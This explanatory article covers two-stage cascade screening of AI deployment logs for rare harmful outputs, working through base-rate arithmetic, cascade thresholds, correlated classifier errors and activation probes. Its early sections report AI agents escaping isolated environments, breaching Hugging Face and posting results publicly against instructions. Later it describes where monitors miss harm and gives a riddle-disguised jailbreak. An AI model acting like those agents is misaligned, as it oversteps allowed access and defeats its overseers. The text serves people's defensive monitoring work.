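# Two-stage screening of AI deployment logs for rare harmful outputs

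## Screening deployment logs for rare harm

AI developers use two-stage screening to look for the very few harmful outputs among the enormous number their models produce. First, a classifier that uses little compute scores every output for how likely it is to be harmful and discards those that look harmless. A slower, more accurate reviewer, often another language model, then examines the rest. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the two-stage system Anthropic built for its Claude models, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for OpenAI's own agents.

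A deployment log is the stored record of what a model did in real use. It is usually divided into exchanges, each consisting of one user input and the model's reply. When the model works as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task over many steps, the log also includes its tool calls (the commands it ran, the files it changed) and often its written reasoning. Investigators sometimes add records from outside the model. For sensitive workloads, OpenAI compares the agent's transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person, according to *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report by Diario TI.

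Much of the screening is for misuse, such as a user getting real help with a weapon. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 survey from the AI governance research institute GovAI, lists monitoring among the safeguards that developers apply at deployment against cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Developers also look for models that act without authorization. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reported in July 2026 that an unreleased OpenAI model, instructed to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Uploading to GitHub is a very ordinary action for an agent, but this upload was a violation because of an instruction earlier in the record.

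Developers still need to search deployment logs after testing a model before release, because some failures are too rare for tests to catch. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) examined 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark and found that some drew a harmful reply only after 10,000 samples or more. A tester who samples one reply to such a request will almost always see a safe one. If users send the request to a deployed model 10,000 times a day, a harmful reply should occur about once a day.

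### Blocking a reply and reviewing the log

A developer can run a classifier while the model is replying and stop the model if the score is bad, before the user has the answer. Blocking prevents the harm, but the classifier must decide based on whatever text exists so far.

A classifier that does well on finished text may not be fit to block unfinished text. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) reports two relevant experiments. One gave Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, each conversation up to the current turn and used its estimated probability of safety as the alarm signal. The other used a small model trained to judge harm token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). False alarms stayed under control in both, but the share of harmful conversations caught differed greatly between the classifier trained for this kind of running judgment and the one that was not. Training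 may not account for the whole gap, because the first experiment used multi-turn conversations and the second used single-turn ones.

A reviewer working from the log afterwards has the complete session, including what the agent did next, and can take minutes over a case, whereas a blocking classifier has a fraction of a second. But the reply has already gone out, so the remaining options are to close the account, stop the agent, or repair the model so that it does not happen again.

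The delay before review varies a good deal. In September 2026 an OpenAI model reached the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person was reviewing the case three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI also replayed the behavior of the agents that had broken into the AI model-hosting platform Hugging Face in July. In the replay, its newer monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents' first escape and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. The replay is weaker evidence than the September case because OpenAI had no such monitors running on those evaluations in July and, as Diario TI notes, nobody has published an independent validation.

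Both cases involve agents that worked for hours, so a review that comes half an hour late can still prevent the worst of the harm. But a user who wanted one paragraph of instructions for a toxin has what he needs as soon as the reply appears. Only blocking the reply can prevent that kind of harm, though developers can still use the log to find the user and the gap in the defenses. Developers therefore have reason to both block outputs and review logs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) argues for several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can limit the damage or raise the alarm.

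### Exchange, session or account

A classifier can only detect harm that is visible in the text it receives, so the choice of text matters as much as the classifier's quality. The narrowest choice is half an exchange, either the input or the reply. *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of research papers from January 2026, reports that Google DeepMind's monitors examine only user inputs, while Anthropic's examine input and reply together. An input monitor can act before the model replies, but it can't detect whether the model then complied. Replies are also hard to assess alone, since one that gives only a temperature and a duration can't be interpreted without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Anthropic's earlier system had vulnerabilities because it examined outputs in isolation, and that the newer classifiers judge each reply in its full conversational context.

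Some harm, such as the GitHub upload, is not visible even in a whole exchange. To detect it, the reviewer needs the session, which is all the exchanges in one conversation or task. For long agent tasks, the session may exceed the model's context window, which is how much it can take in at once. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that OpenAI's investigating agents can review transcripts across several context windows.

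A patient user can evade session-level screening too, by spreading a dangerous project over a month of separate conversations that each look like homework. Only a review of the account would show the pattern, and that is harder to arrange, partly because the developer may not hold the data. OpenAI does not retain some business customers' content, and its existing checks for those customers covered each interaction separately. In August 2026 the company previewed an automated system that looks for patterns across interactions without showing the content to its staff, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse*.

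Wider units take more processing and delay the result, since a full session can't be screened until it ends. A screen can start with single exchanges and add context only for the few that look bad. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes human reviewers reading a flagged interaction alongside the surrounding conversation and relevant behavior over time, because automated systems may detect a worrying signal without fully capturing intent.

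### The arithmetic of rare events

In a hypothetical stream of 10 million exchanges a day, 100 are harmful. The prevalence, or share of exchanges that are harmful, is 1 in 100,000, or 0.001%. A classifier scores every exchange and flags those that score above a threshold the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also flags more harmless ones.

Suppose that at the chosen threshold the classifier flags 90% of the harmful exchanges, which is its recall, and 0.1% of the benign ones, which is its false-alarm rate (also called the false positive rate). The harmful exchanges it fails to flag are misses. Both rates would be excellent for most classification tasks. At these rates, a day's traffic divides as follows.

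| | Harmful | Benign | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | about 10,000 | about 10,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 9,989,900 | about 9,989,910 |
| All | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are truly harmful. Here it is 90 out of 10,090, or just under 1%, so a reviewer would go through about 112 flags for each real case. The flag rate, the share of all exchanges that are flagged, is about 0.1%. The false-alarm rate, the share of benign exchanges that are flagged, is also 0.1%. It is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are false, which is 99%.

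In general, with prevalence π, recall r and false-alarm rate f,

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

When harm is rare, π is tiny and 1 − π is nearly 1, so precision depends mostly on the false-alarm rate f. In the example, perfect recall would add ten true flags and raise precision only to 0.99%, while cutting f to a tenth of its value would raise precision to about 8%. For half the flags to be real at 90% recall, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 9 in every million benign exchanges.

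Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. If a medical test is right 99% of the time and one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson imagined a small installation that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, for a prevalence of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If the rate were 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

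Precision therefore depends on how common harmful outputs are, as well as on the classifier. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes a customer-service system in which 2% of queries contain an error. At that prevalence, the classifier from the running example would have a precision of about 95%, with the same recall and false-alarm rate. If a vendor quotes precision from a test set in which half the examples are harmful, the buyer learns almost nothing about the classifier's precision on live traffic.

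Rarity also makes the exchanges that the classifier lets through look safe, even if the classifier is useless. In the example, about one in a million of them is harmful, but the rate would still be only one in 100,000 if the classifier never flagged anything.

The counts also depend on whether the unit screened is an exchange or a session. Suppose each session in the stream has ten exchanges and each harmful exchange is in a different session. The stream then has a million sessions, 100 of them harmful, so prevalence is ten times as high. A classifier that judged each session as a whole and wrongly flagged 0.1% of benign sessions would raise about 1,000 false alarms, a tenth of the previous number. If a session were instead flagged whenever any one of its exchanges was flagged, each benign session would have ten chances to be wrongly flagged, and with independent errors there would be nearly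 10,000 false alarms.

A monitor's recall depends on which harmful cases are in the test set. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that every monitor it tested was weakest on the harmful requests that the model would answer. It attributes this to the model and monitor both treating blunt wording as evidence of harm. Suppose the model refuses 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests in a test set. A monitor that catches 880 of the refused requests and 20 of the other 100 has an overall recall of 90%, but its recall is only 20% on the requests the model answers, where the monitor could make a difference.

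### What a false alarm costs

When a classifier blocks exchanges, a false alarm means that a user with a legitimate question gets a refusal. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's earlier classifiers made Claude somewhat more likely to refuse benign questions, which frustrated users. United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent* puts the false positive rate on live traffic at 0.38% for the earlier system and 0.05% for its successor. At 10 million exchanges a day, those rates would produce about 38,000 and 5,000 wrongful refusals. Precision may still be very low at the lower rate, but each user meets a wrongful refusal only once in 2,000 exchanges on average, and many developers would accept that for protection against weapons. When a classifier monitors agents, a false alarm can interrupt their work. OpenAI halts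 a flagged process unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

A false alarm in log review doesn't interrupt the user's work, but it does expose what the user wrote. If people read every flagged exchange in the example, they would read about 10,000 innocent ones a day, some of them medical, legal or intimate. Misreading an exchange can have serious consequences. OpenAI's reviewers can ban accounts and may refer imminent threats against other people to law enforcement, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. Keeping staff away from the content protects privacy but makes errors harder to catch. The Indian Express found few details on how OpenAI's pattern-matching system will handle false positives.

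At an assumed five minutes per flag, reviewing 10,090 flags takes about 840 hours, a full working day for more than a hundred people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a miss costs. *From Correlation to Cause* assumes $50 for an error that reaches a customer and $0.42 for a needless check, and finds that the best way to combine monitors changes with the ratio of the two costs and with the base rate. At those prices, the single classifier would save $4,500 a day and waste about $4,200, so it would barely be worth running. Missing a case of help with a nerve agent would cost far more than $50, so a developer looking for weapons misuse can justify far more false alarms per catch.

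More money would not solve this problem, because people who see almost nothing but false alarms stop checking carefully. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most would stop trusting a device long before half its alarms were false. Erbacher and colleagues (2022) revisit his argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and ask analysts to study false positives as closely as true ones. That is sensible advice for improving a classifier, but it does not help a reviewer who has 10,000 flags to clear that day. Raising the threshold would shorten the queue but miss more harmful outputs, so developers put a second, more accurate classifier between the first one and the human reviewer.

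## How a two-stage cascade divides the work

A cascade is a sequence of classifiers in which each one passes on only part of what it receives. The design became well known through face detection. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a detector that examines an image through small windows at many positions and sizes and decides whether each window contains a face, which very few do. *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004), a fuller account, includes a test on 75 million windows containing 507 faces, or about one in 150,000. Faces are even rarer in that test than harmful exchanges are in the hypothetical stream.

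### The rejection cascade

Each stage of the face detector either rejects a window for good or passes it to the next, slower stage. A window counts as a face only if it passes every stage. The first stage checks two simple patterns of light and dark, such as whether the eyes are darker than the cheeks. This takes about 60 processor instructions and removes about half of the windows without faces, while keeping nearly all the faces. The complete detector has 38 stages and needs more than 80,000 operations to run in full, but the early stages reject most windows, so the average window took only 270 instructions.

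Long cascades work because small rates shrink quickly when multiplied, while rates near 100% shrink slowly. If ten stages each keep 99% of the faces and 30% of the non-faces they receive, together they keep 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of the faces and 0.30¹⁰, or about 0.0006%, of the non-faces. A stage doesn't have to be good at telling faces from non-faces, and can wrongly pass three non-faces in ten, as long as it loses very few faces.

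Viola and Jones also compared a cascade with a single large classifier for detecting faces. The single classifier used 200 image features, and the cascade had ten stages with 20 features each. The two were about equally accurate, but the cascade ran almost ten times as fast.

In *Learning a Rare Event Detection Cascade by Direct Feature Selection* (2003), Wu, Rehg and Mullin described face detection as one case of the general problem of finding rare events. They suggested that cascades should also suit network intrusion detection, where an attack may be a few packets among tens of millions. They found a way to train a cascade about 100 times faster with the same accuracy, and concluded that much of the original detector's success came from the cascade design and the choice of image features rather than from the learning algorithm.

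A screen for deployment logs usually has far fewer stages than the 38-stage face detector, because every added stage misses some harmful exchanges and a language model in the second stage can replace many small classifiers. Two-stage designs are also older. An earlier face detector used a fast neural network to find candidate regions for a slower, more accurate network.

### Recall, false alarms and cost

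Let the first stage escalate a share r₁ of the harmful exchanges and a share f₁ of the benign ones. Of the exchanges it receives, let the second stage flag a share r₂ of the harmful ones and f₂ of the benign ones. The system flags an exchange only if the first stage escalates it and the second stage then flags it, so

overall recall = r₁ × r₂

overall false-alarm rate = f₁ × f₂.

These formulas are exact if r₂ and f₂ are measured on escalated traffic. People often multiply the rates that each classifier achieved separately on a general test set, which, as Wu and colleagues note, is correct only if the classifiers make their errors independently.

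The escalation rate e is the share of all traffic that reaches the second stage. With prevalence π,

e = πr₁ + (1 − π)f₁.

When harm is rare, e is almost equal to f₁, because nearly everything the first stage escalates is benign. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange and the second costs c₂, every exchange incurs the first cost and a share e also incurs the second:

cost per exchange = c₁ + e·c₂.

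In the running example, the first stage escalates 98% of the harmful exchanges and 5% of the benign ones, and the second stage flags 92% of the harmful exchanges it receives. If the second stage also flags 0.1% of the benign exchanges it receives, the two stages reduce a day's traffic as follows.

| | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the first stage | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Reach the second stage | 98 | about 500,000 |
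| Flagged at the end | about 90 | about 500 |

The cascade's overall recall is 0.98 × 0.92, or about 90%, the same as for the single classifier in the earlier example. But it raises 500 false alarms a day instead of about 10,000, so precision increases from just under 1% to about 15%. At five minutes a flag, review time falls from about 840 hours a day to about 49.

About one in 5,100 exchanges escalated by the first stage is harmful, which is 20 times the original prevalence. Harm is still so rare that, for half of the final flags to be correct, the second stage can wrongly flag only about 0.018% of the benign exchanges it receives.

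### Why the two thresholds differ

The second stage examines only the exchanges that the first stage flags, so it can't catch anything the first stage misses. A false alarm at the first stage only leads to an extra run of the second. Developers therefore set the first threshold low, accepting many false alarms to keep recall high. They set the second threshold to keep false alarms down, because a false alarm at that stage wastes a reviewer's time or frustrates a user.

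Ordinary training doesn't produce a first stage like this because, as Viola and Jones note in *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, machine learning algorithms are typically designed for low error rather than extremely high detection rates. On the example stream, a classifier that discarded everything would make only 100 errors a day, while the useful first stage makes about 500,000, nearly all of them harmless outputs that it escalates. For their face detector, Viola and Jones lowered the threshold of each stage after training. Their two-feature first stage could then detect every face in the validation data, but it also passed half of the non-faces.

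Overall recall cannot exceed r₁. In the example, even a perfect second stage would catch only 98 harmful exchanges and miss the other two. The same limit applies to each kind of harm separately. If the first stage escalates only 20% of the harmful requests that the model would answer, the system catches at most 20% of them. *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (2026), which describes a cascade for photographs of crops, calls this limit a hard error boundary. That cascade misses any damaged plants that its first stage passes as healthy.

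The crop cascade also had the opposite problem. At one threshold, its first stage escalated 55% of the healthy crops, and all of those were falsely diagnosed as damaged. A low first-stage threshold is safe only if the second stage can reject the first stage's false positives.

Lowering the first threshold to catch more harmful exchanges also increases the second stage's workload. Suppose that raising r₁ from 98% to 99% would double the escalation rate to 10%. The second stage would then have to process twice as many exchanges, and one more harmful exchange a day would reach it. False alarms would also increase, but probably not double, since the additional exchanges have lower first-stage scores and should be easier to clear.

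A low rate of harmful outputs in the discarded traffic does not show that the first threshold is well chosen. As with the single classifier's unflagged exchanges, the rate can be low simply because harmful outputs are rare. The abstract of the 2001 paper by Viola and Jones claims statistical guarantees that discarded regions are unlikely to contain the object, but even a poor filter can meet that standard when the object is rare.

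### When the first stage pays for itself

Without a first stage, the second stage would have to read everything, at a cost of c₂ per exchange. The cascade is cheaper if c₁ + e·c₂ < c₂, or, after rearranging,

1 − e > c₁/c₂.

A two-stage cascade saves money only if the share of traffic that the first stage discards exceeds the ratio of its cost per item to the second stage's. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) derives the same condition for systems that call an expensive language model only if a cheaper model's answer fails a check.

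In the example, the first stage discards 95% of the traffic. If it costs 1 unit per exchange and the second stage costs 100, the cascade costs 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units per exchange, compared with 100 for running the second stage on everything. Making the first stage cheaper would save little more, because the second stage accounts for 5 of the 6 units. If the first stage cost half as much as the second, the cascade would still be cheaper than the second stage alone, at 55 units per exchange.

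The calculation assumes that escalated exchanges cost as much to review as any others, but they may well be longer. Elbakoury and colleagues give an example in which sending only 2% of requests to a model 25 times as expensive appears to cut costs by a factor of 16.9. If those requests are 100 times as long as the rest, the true factor is 1.46. In the screening example, if the average escalated exchange cost 400 units to review and the average over all traffic were still 100, the cascade would cost 21 units per exchange instead of 6, which is still a good saving.

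The break-even condition also leaves out the people who read the flags, who are in effect an expensive third stage. With three stages, a first stage that fails the two-stage test can still be worth having. Elbakoury and colleagues show this with stages that cost 1, 2 and 100 units. The first stage settles only 10% of cases, while the two-stage condition requires 50%. But the second stage can't settle those cases, so without the first stage they would all go to the third, and the average cost would rise from 12.8 units to 22. A first stage in log screening could likewise lower the average cost by discarding benign exchanges that the second stage would have flagged for a person to read.

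The condition also omits the two harmful exchanges that the first stage misses each day. If one miss could be catastrophic, a developer may prefer to run the better classifier on more traffic, even though the cascade is cheaper.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

The 500 false alarms in the example assume that the second stage wrongly flags only 0.1% of the benign exchanges it receives, which may be far too optimistic. The first stage has already removed easy cases such as recipes and holiday plans. The benign exchanges that remain include toxicology homework, security audits and crime fiction, which the second stage is also likely to misclassify. If it wrongly flags 1% of them, it produces about 5,000 false alarms a day, precision drops below 2%, and reviewers have about 424 hours of work instead of 49.

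The same second-stage classifier could produce either figure. Run on the whole stream, it might, for example, wrongly flag 0.1% of benign exchanges, or about 10,000 a day. The cascade removes only the false flags on exchanges that the first stage screens out, which could be few or many of the 10,000.

| Second-stage errors that fall on escalated traffic | False-alarm rate on escalated benign exchanges | False alarms a day | Precision |
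|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent of the first stage) | 0.1% | about 500 | about 15% |
| 50% | 1% | about 5,000 | just under 2% |
| 100% | 2% | about 10,000 | just under 1% |

In the last row the first stage has saved a great deal of computation but has not prevented a single false alarm.

Medical statisticians have a formula for this, because doctors also give a second test only to patients who are positive on the first. Let g₂ be the second stage's false-alarm rate on all benign traffic. Then

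overall false-alarm rate = f₁ × g₂ + covariance,

where the covariance measures how far the two stages' false alarms coincide more often than chance would produce. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, gives the formula in an equivalent form, along with a matching one for recall. Here f₁ × g₂ is 0.005% and the overall rate in the 1% case is 0.05%, so the covariance is 0.045%.

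Dividing that covariance by √(f₁(1 − f₁)g₂(1 − g₂)), as in *Comparison of Two Bayesian Methods*, gives a correlation coefficient of only about 0.07, but here that correlation multiplies the false alarms by ten. Even when every second-stage error falls on escalated traffic, the coefficient is only about 0.14, because one stage fires so much more often than the other. A developer who uses this coefficient to check whether two classifiers are independent could easily be misled, because most people would dismiss a correlation of 0.07 as negligible.

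Correlation can also help, because classifiers that agree on benign exchanges may also agree on harmful ones. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* notes that when two tests are positively dependent, the second is more sensitive among people who were positive on the first. But the gain is small when the first stage already escalates almost all the harm. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives an upper limit on the covariance, which implies that a cascade can't catch more harm than its weaker stage would alone. If the second stage's recall on all harmful exchanges were 92%, perfect agreement on those exchanges would raise overall recall from about 90% to 92%. Perfect agreement on benign exchanges would multiply the false alarms by 20.

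How strongly errors coincide depends on the classifiers, but face detectors give some idea of how hard the examples that pass earlier stages can be. Viola and Jones observed that later stages receive harder examples and so have higher false-alarm rates at the same recall. When Wu and colleagues rebuilt the detector, they had to stop after 28 stages. The next stage, set to keep 99.9% of the faces, also kept more than 97% of the non-faces, and adding several hundred more features did not help. Two-stage screens have far fewer stages, so the effect should be milder.

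*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) provides a more recent measurement, from cascades in which a cheap AI model grades material against a rubric and passes the cases it is unsure of to a second AI judge. The second judge repeated between 80.5% and 92.8% of the errors the cheap judge made where it was most confident, against a baseline of 33.6% to 63.7%. The cascade therefore had few chances to be more accurate than the second judge alone. Grading differs from looking for rare harm, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to deployment logs, but they are a good reason to doubt that two AI models make independent errors.

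Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, analyze two-stage screening in automated tests that try to provoke harmful replies from a model. If the two stages make independent errors, their likelihood ratios (recall divided by false-alarm rate) multiply. In their example, 5% of attacks succeed, and a simple scorer that catches 90% of the successes and flags 30% of the failures has a precision of 14%. Adding an independent judge that catches 85% of the successes and flags 10% of the failures raises precision to 57%. As the judge's errors become more like the scorer's, the judge's ratio falls toward 1 and the gain disappears. These numbers come from a model of the process, not an experiment.

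Noumi and colleagues conclude that the second stage should come from a different provider, use a different kind of evidence, or check a property that the first stage's model can't fake. Giving the same model two different prompts is not enough. This advice helps against shared blind spots, but some exchanges are hard for any reader to judge. A question about handling a pathogen may look the same whether a laboratory technician or a terrorist asks it, and a model from another company has no better way to tell them apart. More context, such as the rest of the session, might help.

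Developers should measure the second stage on traffic that the first stage escalated. A second stage may do very well on randomly chosen exchanges that include hardly any of the kind it will have to judge. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* similarly notes that when a study gives some tests only to patients with certain earlier results, accuracy estimates that ignore this are generally biased.

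### Three decision rules

In the simplest cascade, the first stage can only dismiss an exchange or escalate it, so the more accurate second classifier has checked every final flag. *HydroJEV* (2026), a system that looks for cyberattacks and faults in water networks, follows this rule because dismissing a real attack as harmless is its most serious error. Its fast screen can settle a case only as benign. In a stricter version, a language model reviews the case unless a second method agrees that it is benign. If the fast screen fails to run, the case always goes to review. A log screen needs the same precaution, because otherwise an exchange that crashes the first classifier would never be reviewed.

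Escalating an exchange when either of two cheap screens flags it catches more harmful exchanges but also escalates more benign ones. If each screen misses 2% of the harmful exchanges and escalates 5% of the benign ones, and their errors are independent, together they miss only 0.04% of the harmful exchanges but escalate nearly 10% of the benign ones. At the earlier prices, the cost per exchange would roughly double, from 6 units to just under 12. If the screens tend to miss the same exchanges, the developer pays nearly as much but catches fewer of the harmful ones.

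A second rule uses two cut-offs. The first stage discards exchanges that score below the lower cut-off, immediately flags those above the upper one, and escalates only those in between. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use this rule at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They describe a simple version in which both cut-offs are equally far from the first stage's normal threshold, but they prefer to choose each one separately, which makes sense when one type of error, a false alarm or a miss, is much worse than the other.

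Flagging the top scores immediately saves time, which matters if the system is blocking replies. It also keeps the second stage from missing some obvious cases. But any false alarm above the upper cut-off is flagged without a second check. Suppose that in the running example 40 of the harmful exchanges score above it, along with one in 10,000 of the benign ones. The cascade would then catch about 93 harmful exchanges instead of 90, but the top band would add about 1,000 false alarms to the 500 from the middle band. Precision would fall from 15% to about 6%. The upper cut-off would also save almost no computation, because only about 1,000 of the 500,000 escalated exchanges would skip the second stage. For log review, where a few seconds' delay does no harm, the upper cut-off is hard to justify unless false alarms above it are extremely rare.

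The rule also relies on the first stage's confidence, which may be a poor guide to whether its verdict is correct. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the cheap judge was more confident in a randomly chosen correct verdict than in a randomly chosen wrong one between 57% and 70% of the time on six sets of material. On a seventh, the figure was 49%, no better than chance.

The third rule bases the final decision on a weighted sum of both scores. Under the first two rules, the second stage treats an exchange that barely reached it the same as one with a very high first score. *Multi-Stage Transfer Learning with an Application to Selection Process* (2020) describes "soft" classifiers as a way to avoid losing information about the first score between stages. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses this kind of sum after escalating an exchange. When the first score exceeds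 a threshold, a second classifier examines the exchange, and the system averages the two classifiers' logits, which are the logarithms of the odds that each gives to the exchange being harmful.

Averaging the two stages' scores can reverse a decision based on the second score alone. Suppose exchange A gets a logit of 0 from the first stage and 2 from the second, while exchange B gets 4 and 1. A threshold of 1.5 on the second score flags only A. The same threshold on the average flags only B, since A averages 1 and B averages 2.5. If the two scores carry independent evidence, B is more likely to be harmful, because independent likelihood ratios multiply and so their logarithms add. But if both classifiers react to the same alarming word, adding their scores counts that word twice.

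Averaging the two stages' scores takes almost no extra computation, because the first stage has already produced its score, so it is worth trying in any cascade whose scores are comparable. It can't recover an exchange that the first stage discarded, and it helps most when the two stages use different evidence. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports only modest gains from combining two separate text classifiers, and larger gains from combining a text classifier with an activation probe, which uses the monitored model's internal computations instead of its text.

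## The fast first stage

Several kinds of classifier use little enough compute to score every exchange. Small language models, compact text encoders and topical filters work from the text. Activation probes reuse the monitored model's computations, so they need far less compute but are specific to that model.

### Classifiers that work from text

Developers can turn a language model into a classifier by replacing its final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a score. They then fine-tune the model (train it further) on labeled examples. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built classifiers this way from models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Such a classifier needs only text, so it can screen logs from any model, including another company's. It also starts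 with a broad knowledge of language, though a smaller model usually has less. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports tests in which Anthropic set two such classifiers to refuse the same share of ordinary conversations. The smaller one let through more jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

The drawback is that a separate model must process every token of every exchange. Anthropic's first cascade used a first-stage model about a third the size and cost of the second, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. A free first stage would therefore have saved about 77% of the total cost, compared with a sixth in the running example.

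A compact text encoder is smaller still. It processes the whole text in one pass and outputs scores for a set of labels, without generating any words. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes encoders with 145 million to 209 million parameters that check for harmful content and personal data at once. Under heavy load, one encoder handled 193 requests a second on a single A100, a data-center graphics processor. At that rate, one processor could score 16.7 million requests a day. This would be more than enough for the whole example stream if the traffic arrived evenly and the exchanges were no longer than the test requests.

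These encoders do well on user prompts but badly on replies. Minko and colleagues measured this with F1, which combines precision and recall into one score out of 100. On one set of prompts, the two smallest encoders scored 80.2, close to the 81.5 of WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter model. On replies in a multilingual test, the same two encoders scored about 49 and the largest encoder scored 59, while the best language model scored 79. Length is also a problem, because the training examples had at most 384 tokens, while the exchanges about chemical and biological weapons in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) averaged about 3,000 tokens.

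The saving also depends on the second-stage model. With requests arriving one at a time, the fastest encoder took 0.019 seconds, WildGuard took 0.744, and YuFeng-XGuard, the most accurate model in the comparison, took 0.051. If compute is proportional to time, an encoder placed in front of YuFeng-XGuard would have to discard more than 37% of traffic to save any compute. That is easy when harm is rare, but the saving is much smaller than the difference in model size suggests.

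A topical filter checks only whether an exchange concerns a sensitive subject. *Constitutional Classifiers++* quotes OpenAI's description of one in the GPT-5 safeguards, a fast classifier that determines whether content is related to biology. Only related content goes on to a second check, which takes more compute. Such a filter is easy to train because the developer can use ordinary biology questions as examples and doesn't need any harmful ones.

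However, the filter will miss some of its subject if it escalates much less than that subject's share of traffic. If 4% of the example stream concerned biology, the filter would escalate about 4%, nearly all of it harmless. The approach suits subjects that few users ask about. It works poorly for cyberattacks because, as Kramár and colleagues point out, harmful requests closely resemble defensive security work and somewhat resemble ordinary programming, which is even more common. A filter that escalated all programming would send much of the original traffic to the second stage.

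Topical filters also miss harm in subjects that nobody listed and in listed subjects that are disguised. *Constitutional Classifiers++* includes a jailbreak that disguises a request for how to make hydrochloric acid as a riddle about capturing "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". A filter that relies on chemical vocabulary would probably miss it.

### How a probe works

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token. These activations carry information about the text so far, which the model uses to predict what comes next. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

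z_t = w · a_t + b

p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t)).

Here a_t is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The logit z_t can be any number, and p_t is the estimated probability, calculated from z_t, that the exchange is harmful. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 4 gives about 98% and −4 gives about 2%. To use several layers, the developer joins their activation lists end to end to form a_t. Training adjusts only w and b and does not change the monitored model. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, He and colleagues' probe had about 262,000 parameters, while fine-tuning the same model as a text classifier added about 90 million.

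A formula this simple can work only if the model's activations already separate harmful from harmless text fairly cleanly. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that they do, though its probes are much larger, with 12.6 million parameters. Those probes reached an F1 of 99 on one benchmark but only 83 and 84 on two others, so a near-perfect score on one kind of harmful text is weak evidence that a probe will do as well on another.

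He and colleagues tested a probe on harmful requests written in five simple ciphers that Llama-3.1-8B could not interpret. The probe did little better than chance. They then fine-tuned the model to understand the ciphers, without changing the probe. The probe's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful exchange scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, rose from about 60% to about 99%. The probe was evidently responding to the meaning the model had extracted, not to the characters in the text. A probe is therefore unlikely to detect a meaning the model has missed, but a model that can't decipher a request is also unlikely to answer it usefully.

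One pass through the model can supply several scores. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a probe that scores every token for eight types of request, one of them harmless, and also for unsafe replies and invented facts, so it can also serve as a topical filter. *PGuard* (2026) describes a method that scores the user's input before the reply begins and produces another score with each new token, so the same signal can be used to block a reply or recorded in the log.

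McKenzie and colleagues took an early step toward using probes in cascades by training them on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B to recognize high-stakes interactions. This category includes medical and investment advice, so it is much broader than misuse. The probes were about as accurate overall as language-model classifiers with 8 billion to 12 billion parameters and used roughly a millionth of the compute. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language model caught 55%. They propose using probes as an initial filter with a false-alarm rate of 20% to 40%. On the example stream, even a 20% rate would send two million benign exchanges a day to the second stage, four times as many as the example's first stage does.

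### From token scores to one verdict

A probe produces a score at every token, but the developer needs one decision for the exchange. The developer can combine the scores in several ways, and different methods can give completely different results.

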